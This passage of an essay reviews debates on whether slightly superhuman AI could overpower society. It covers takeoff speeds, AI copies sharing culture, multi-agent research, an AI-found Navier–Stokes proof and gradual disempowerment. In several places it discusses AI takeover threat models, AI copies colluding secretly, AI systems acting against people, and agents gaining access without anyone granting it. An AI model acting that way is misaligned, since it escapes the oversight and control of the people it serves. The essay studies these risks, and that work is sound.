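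That last step assumes a single scale of difficulty. Curing every disease may well be harder than overthrowing a government, but it may also require different knowledge and access. If power depends on money, allies and trust, as Grace believes, a system built for medicine may not be equally good at politics. Jenner and Treutlein could answer that people will also want political results, as their election example suggests.

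They concede a good deal to Grace about timing, since their argument doesn't require the first superhuman AI to be dangerous. There could be a period, perhaps a long one, in which AI systems outdo individual people but can't overpower society. People could use that time to study the systems and correct their faults. Grace in turn accepts that enough AI capability could take over, so the two sides hold similar views about what might eventually happen.

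Jenner and Treutlein doubt that the warning would be enough. They think it quite likely that fixing faults as they appear will stop working too soon. People might not notice that things were going wrong, or a safety method might work up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail.

One commenter objected that the level of ability an AI needs to take over changes over time. Modern weapons have made each soldier far more powerful than one with a sword and shield, and 168 Spanish soldiers began the conquest of the Inca Empire. By Jenner and Treutlein's reasoning, a single soldier should eventually be able to conquer the world. That hasn't happened, because everyone else's weapons improved too and because anyone attempting a coup needs others' help. People may likewise get better at controlling AI, partly by using other AI systems.

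One of the pair agreed that their reply hadn't dealt with this point well, and then answered, in part, that AI might improve too fast for society's defences to keep up.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) also concerns systems well past the human level. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's first premise is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. Grace's argument about slightly superhuman systems applies to the time before such an AI exists, so it doesn't contradict this premise. How long that time lasts depends on the speed of takeoff, which is AI's progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

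### Was the step from ape to human a warning?

Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff draws on the same history as Henrich's book. Humans separated from chimpanzees only a few million years ago, and natural selection can't have added many genes in that time. In the debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky says roughly that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the world. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough to build nuclear power plants. He concludes that a small change in a mind's design can greatly increase what it can do, and that AI developers might stumble on such a change.

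Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and so usually comes first. AI that is merely very powerful should therefore appear before AI that is incredibly powerful. Chimpanzees look like an exception because evolution wasn't selecting them for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture. Evolution favors individuals that have surviving offspring, and an individual gains little by passing knowledge on to the next generation. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture could therefore go unused for a long time. AI developers continually select for usefulness, so they should find such improvements early, and usefulness should rise more smoothly.

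Richard Ngo examined this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and found it plausible but "far from fully convincing". He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to AI. If Christiano's argument requires both and they are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because his estimates were rough and left out many considerations.

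Ngo doubts the argument about apes because culture may have been nearly useless to them until their other abilities improved. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of copying lasts 1/(1 − p) steps on average, counting the one that fails. That is 10 steps when p is 90%, 20 when it is 95% and 100 when it is 99%. A steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore produce a sudden improvement in culture, even if evolution had been selecting for culture throughout. AI might also improve in sudden jumps like this.

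He doubts developers because they overlook things too. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Researchers also don't design a modern network's inner workings directly. They use a training process, which may reward what is easy to measure and miss what matters, much as evolution did. Computing power also keeps growing, so an idea discovered late may cause a bigger jump than it would have earlier.

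A commenter on Ngo's post thought that he had set Christiano too hard a test, because developers don't have to find every good idea as long as they keep judging AI systems by their usefulness. Evolution never selected apes for usefulness in this way. This seems right as a reading of Christiano, and it makes his argument less fragile than one would think from the 15% figure. It doesn't remove the problem of copying, though, because that jump comes from how culture works rather than from a lack of selection.

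### A one-time step, or one of several

In a 2021 online discussion, another commenter accepted Henrich's account and agreed that humans rose suddenly, but denied that AI would repeat this. The commenter argued that a species can go a very long time without accumulating culture, but that its abilities take off once it can accumulate even a little. On this view, accumulating culture slightly faster than humans do would bring no comparable jump, so a slightly superhuman AI would join the human economy as a brilliant professor might, rather than found its own civilisation.

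In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope roughly estimates how much culture sped up the accumulation of information. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. Pope supposes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one adjustment. Before culture, everything an animal had learned was lost when it died. If culture saves even one part in 10,000 of what people learn, humans accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than evolution does.

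Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they already put most of their computing power into learning. The ratio is only illustrative, because it is calculated as if a change in a brain and a change in a gene pool were the same size. But the explanation doesn't depend on the exact ratio, and it accounts for the human jump without any sudden improvement in individual brains. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research, but expects it to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture.

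Yudkowsky had already answered this kind of argument in Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021). Ngo said that learning more about human evolution had made the analogy with AI less convincing, since the sudden arrival of culture wouldn't happen again. Yudkowsky agreed that AI would lack some of the causes behind the human jump, but said it would have others. For instance, developers can run more and more of an AI, whereas brains can't grow at will or join together. He concludes from human history that complicated systems often contain thresholds, and that AI will probably have some "weird" ones.

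Yudkowsky's clearest example of a threshold comes from nuclear physics. If each neutron in a reactor leads on average to 0.999 new ones, almost none of an initial 1,000 will be left after 10,000 rounds, but if each leads to 1.001, there will be about 22 million. Yudkowsky thinks that AI systems improving themselves could cross a similar threshold. Henrich's Tasmanian model also has a threshold, in the number of learners. The zero-to-one argument shows that humans have already crossed the threshold for culture, but it doesn't rule out a separate one for self-improvement. The possibility of such a threshold doesn't establish where it lies, or whether AI will cross it in a month or in ten years.

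Ngo replied that people will smooth out the thresholds by doing whatever AI can't yet do. Early humans had no other intelligent species to do what they couldn't or to teach them culture. Ngo thinks their rise would have been more gradual if they had. This is a strong argument about how useful AI will be at work, where a system that can do nine tenths of a job is valuable if a person does the rest. It is weaker for an AI acting against people, because they would not want to help it. Such an AI might be harmless while it needed human help, then suddenly become dangerous when it no longer did. Yudkowsky said his own view already included something like Ngo's point, which was why he expected AI to have little effect on economic growth until it could bypass the human economy entirely.

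Even a gradual takeoff could be quick by ordinary standards. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares smooth progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. It reports Tom Davidson's estimate that AI will take about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems following within another year. On that schedule, people would have about four years to learn from the weaker systems before they faced the stronger ones.

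## The reply that AI systems would be better at culture than humans

If humans dominate because they share and accumulate knowledge, then a machine that does both better has more of what made humans powerful. People who make this reply accept most of Grace's and Henrich's history but draw a more worrying lesson from it. The owners of a slightly superhuman AI could run a hundred thousand copies of it, so it wouldn't have to join the Manhattan Project as one recruit among a hundred thousand.

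### Copies that learn from one another

Ngo made a version of this argument in 2020. He thought that humans became smart through cultural evolution and that the standard arguments for AI risk ignored this. He expected three factors to become important once AI reached roughly human level: replication, since anyone who has one trained system can run many; cultural learning, in which the systems learn from one another; and recursive improvement, in which they help to improve their own training. Ngo thought that AI probably had larger advantages in computing power, algorithms and data, which already drive its progress, but he concentrated on the other three factors because people had discussed them less.

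In Daniel Filan's podcast episode *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo imagined 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists with their thinking and their computers sped up a thousandfold. They would do 1,000 years of thinking in one calendar year, though Ngo granted that they would find it harder to deal with the outside world. He also doubted that having many AI systems would make AI safer, because copies of the first system would share its goals, whether or not those matched what people want.

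In 2025 another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, put the case to Henrich himself in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. Patel had in mind future systems that can do anything a person can do at a computer. A copy of an AI starts with everything the original knew, while each human child has to learn everything from scratch. Patel also expects such systems to exchange their internal states directly instead of compressing their thoughts into words, and he sees no fixed limit on their numbers. He suggested that people would look to them like the isolated Tasmanians.

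Patel's best example is a company. Nobody knows how to reproduce what made SpaceX work well, and even successful firms tend to lose their culture as people leave. If the staff were software, the owner could copy the whole firm a thousand times, assign the copies different problems, and test different ways of making decisions.

### Henrich's cautions

Henrich told Patel that AI had great potential for expanding the collective brain, but that he had no strong opinions about how far it would go. He worried about where new ideas come from. Many human innovations began as copying mistakes that happened to work better, and others came from chance meetings. Henrich cited research that tracked people's phones in Silicon Valley and found that companies cite each other's patents more when their employees use the same coffee shops.

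Wars, pandemics, bad weather and economic crises also force people to change what they do, and Henrich worried that a very uniform population of AI systems would get too few such shocks. Exact copying could do harm, since a way of working that suits one decade may fail in the next. He thought keeping many different variants could solve that last problem.

Henrich's Tasmanian model can illustrate the worry about copying, though he built it to describe people learning crafts. Perfect copying reduces α, the typical loss, to zero, so no skill ever disappears. But identical copies all get the same results, so β, the scatter, is also zero, and skills don't improve, however many copies there are.

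Software can avoid this decline because its owner can store the best version and let other copies experiment. The harder Tasmanian skill, with an α/β of 8 and 800 learners, declines on average. The chance that at least one learner beats the old master is 1 − exp(−800e^(−8)), or about 24% per generation. In the other 76% of generations, the skill gets worse when the old master dies. If the owner of the software has stored the old version, no skill is lost in a bad generation, and the improvements add up.

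This only works if someone can tell which version is better. A program's speed takes seconds to measure, but the value of a new institution may take centuries to appear. Henrich's example was the small monogamous family. He thinks one branch of Christianity spread it through Europe, with large, unplanned effects, and he wasn't sure that an AI would have thought of it.

### What models inherit from text

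AI systems already inherit a great deal from human culture. Henry Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that a large model consists mainly of this inheritance. They compare such models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others know. A market price condenses many facts about production into one number, and a model similarly condenses an enormous body of text, losing detail in the process. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

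On this account, models are most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. That could make culture more uniform, much as Henrich fears, although Farrell and colleagues suggest that groups of differing models could debate one another and produce new combinations. They also argue that transmission is useless unless somebody discovers things to transmit, and they wrote in March 2025 that AI systems were still "very far" from the human ability to make discoveries. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The point about inheritance has held up better than the 2025 claim about discovery, because AI systems made substantial discoveries in 2026.

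Anthropologists have written down how to prepare cassava, so a model can learn the procedure without growing up among people who use it. But text leaves out the tacit knowledge that Grace mentioned, such as which rules people in an office ignore. Lacking that knowledge is an obstacle for a newly trained system, but it may be a smaller one for a population of copies. Each person has to learn an unwritten routine separately, whereas if one AI system learned it on the job, its owner might be able to pass it on to all the others.

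### When a team of agents beats one

Patel's collective brain also requires AI systems to work well together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AI agents, which are language models that plan and act over many steps. It compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, and gave each the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

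The best team result, 80.8% better than a single agent's, was on financial analysis that divides easily into parts. The worst was on a planning task in which each step depends on the one before, and every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on that task. Teams also tended to lose their advantage where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

Kim's team attributes much of the disadvantage of using several agents to communication. A single agent can use its whole history, while agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages. Today's agents therefore have the same problem as humans, which Patel expects future systems to avoid. Errors also grew 17.2-fold on the way to the final answer when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, compared with 4.4-fold under a central coordinator.

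*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found a limit in software development. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. In its experiments, each agent generated the least text when there were about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination added more text than the extra help saved.

These experiments show that a crowd of agents isn't automatically a collective brain, but not that agents coordinate worse than people. No human teams attempted the same tasks, and human teams also lose time to meetings and misunderstandings. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents equal budgets, so each team member had less to work with than an agent working alone. That is the right way to test whether teamwork is efficient, but an owner who badly wants a result can pay for a larger budget.

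### Do AI systems have new ideas?

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts. Some of the shortfall may come from missing tacit knowledge, because new employees learn from colleagues much of what makes a report good enough for a particular office.

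An August 2026 experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gives a more favourable picture. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train small models out of ten faults, such as flattering users or lying under pressure. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They posted every result, with its code, to a shared forum and leaderboard, so each agent could copy the most successful method so far and try to improve it. This is close to how Henrich thinks fishing nets improve, except that the copying was exact and each trial took about half an hour of training.

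For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But being able to make that many attempts is the advantage that cheap copies provide. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

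The agents' scores kept rising while the variety of their methods stayed flat or fell slightly. The agents seem to have improved mostly by refining familiar kinds of method, although the researchers sorted the methods into families taken from earlier literature and could have overlooked a new kind. This makes the two sets of findings easier to reconcile, because agents that reuse existing ideas can still make rapid progress where a benchmark scores every attempt. In Epoch's tasks, a person has to judge the work.

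### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

The largest example so far comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a computer-checked proof that a smooth flow can break down this way when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

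Multiplying those figures gives 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. The true figure is lower because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through. An agent-hour is also not the same as a person-hour. Still, the total is roughly a year's work for a research institute of 440 people. This fits Grace's claim that achievements on the scale of a society take effort on that scale. But a company can now assemble such effort quickly. An institute would need years to hire 440 mathematicians, while OpenAI needed less than four days and, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), "millions of dollars".

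OpenAI's staff supplied some of what Henrich feared a population of copies would lack. They gave groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. A team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours, and the staff passed the solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Later the staff used an AI tool to collect each group's most useful insights and share them with the others. People therefore arranged both the variety of approaches and the exchange of ideas, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

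It's unclear from the proof how much the size of the workforce mattered, because OpenAI was also using a new model that was far more capable than its predecessor. The problem may have been a level 10 problem in the sense of Grace's footnote, one that needed a better mind more than a bigger workforce.

How much the result depended on other people's work is also disputed. Scientific American credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the idea of attacking the problem through the outside force. Most experts had left the force out, assuming it made no difference. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent about a year developing the approach with the help of language models. In August they proved that the equations for fluids without viscosity break down under a smooth force.

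OpenAI began its own effort on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster did not accuse anyone of taking the pair's work, but said that hardly anyone else was following this route and that a model wouldn't find it within days from the problem statement alone. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the unpublished work, that it had assigned agents to versions of the problem with and without a force, and that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. It said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely.

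Even by OpenAI's account, the Navier–Stokes agents could consult a stored copy of the internet, and a rumour about human work had prompted the effort. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, these agents started from a large body of human knowledge and added to it very quickly, which is what Ngo and Patel expect.

### Who would hold the power

The agents didn't own the computers they ran on, and OpenAI decided what they worked on. Grace expects this to remain normal, with people keeping the earnings and legal rights, so AI systems could be excellent at culture and still lack the resources, rights and access that turn ability into power. But people don't fully control that access, since AI agents have sometimes gained it without anyone granting it.

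The commenter who answered Jenner and Treutlein with the comparison to soldiers also developed Grace's hope. As long as people own most property, working within the market economy might serve AI systems' interests best. The commenter thought this depended mainly on whether AI systems would collude. Copies of one model have much more in common than human conspirators do, but secret coordination is hard. The commenter added that making AI more cooperative could therefore make matters better or worse. This is awkward for anyone who wants a well-connected population of AI systems doing research, because the connections that help them share discoveries could also help them conspire.

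One of the pair answered that collusion was likely at some point but not necessary for things to go wrong. Even if nobody noticed AI systems breaking any laws, and people owned the whole economy on paper, people might find it harder and harder to get the results they wanted. The commenter wasn't sure that this would be worse than the present, because people already deal with corporations and states that outwit them, and still live far better than Stone Age people, who had more direct control over their lives. The reply was that the benefits might continue for a while and then reverse if AI systems went too far in pursuing measurable substitutes for what people want.

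*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives a fuller account of how this kind of loss could happen. It argues that people may hand over influence step by step, without any AI system seizing it. Firms and governments have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. Each decision to replace people with AI may be sensible for the organisation that makes it, but together these decisions make firms and governments need people less. Grace's point about wages does little to answer this argument, because people could lose influence this way even if AI systems owned nothing.

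The argument is less convincing where people have power by right rather than because they are useful. Politicians still compete for the votes of retired people, who do little paid work. But retired people live in states that depend on other people's labour. No state has yet had to decide how much votes should count when it needs hardly any of its citizens to work.
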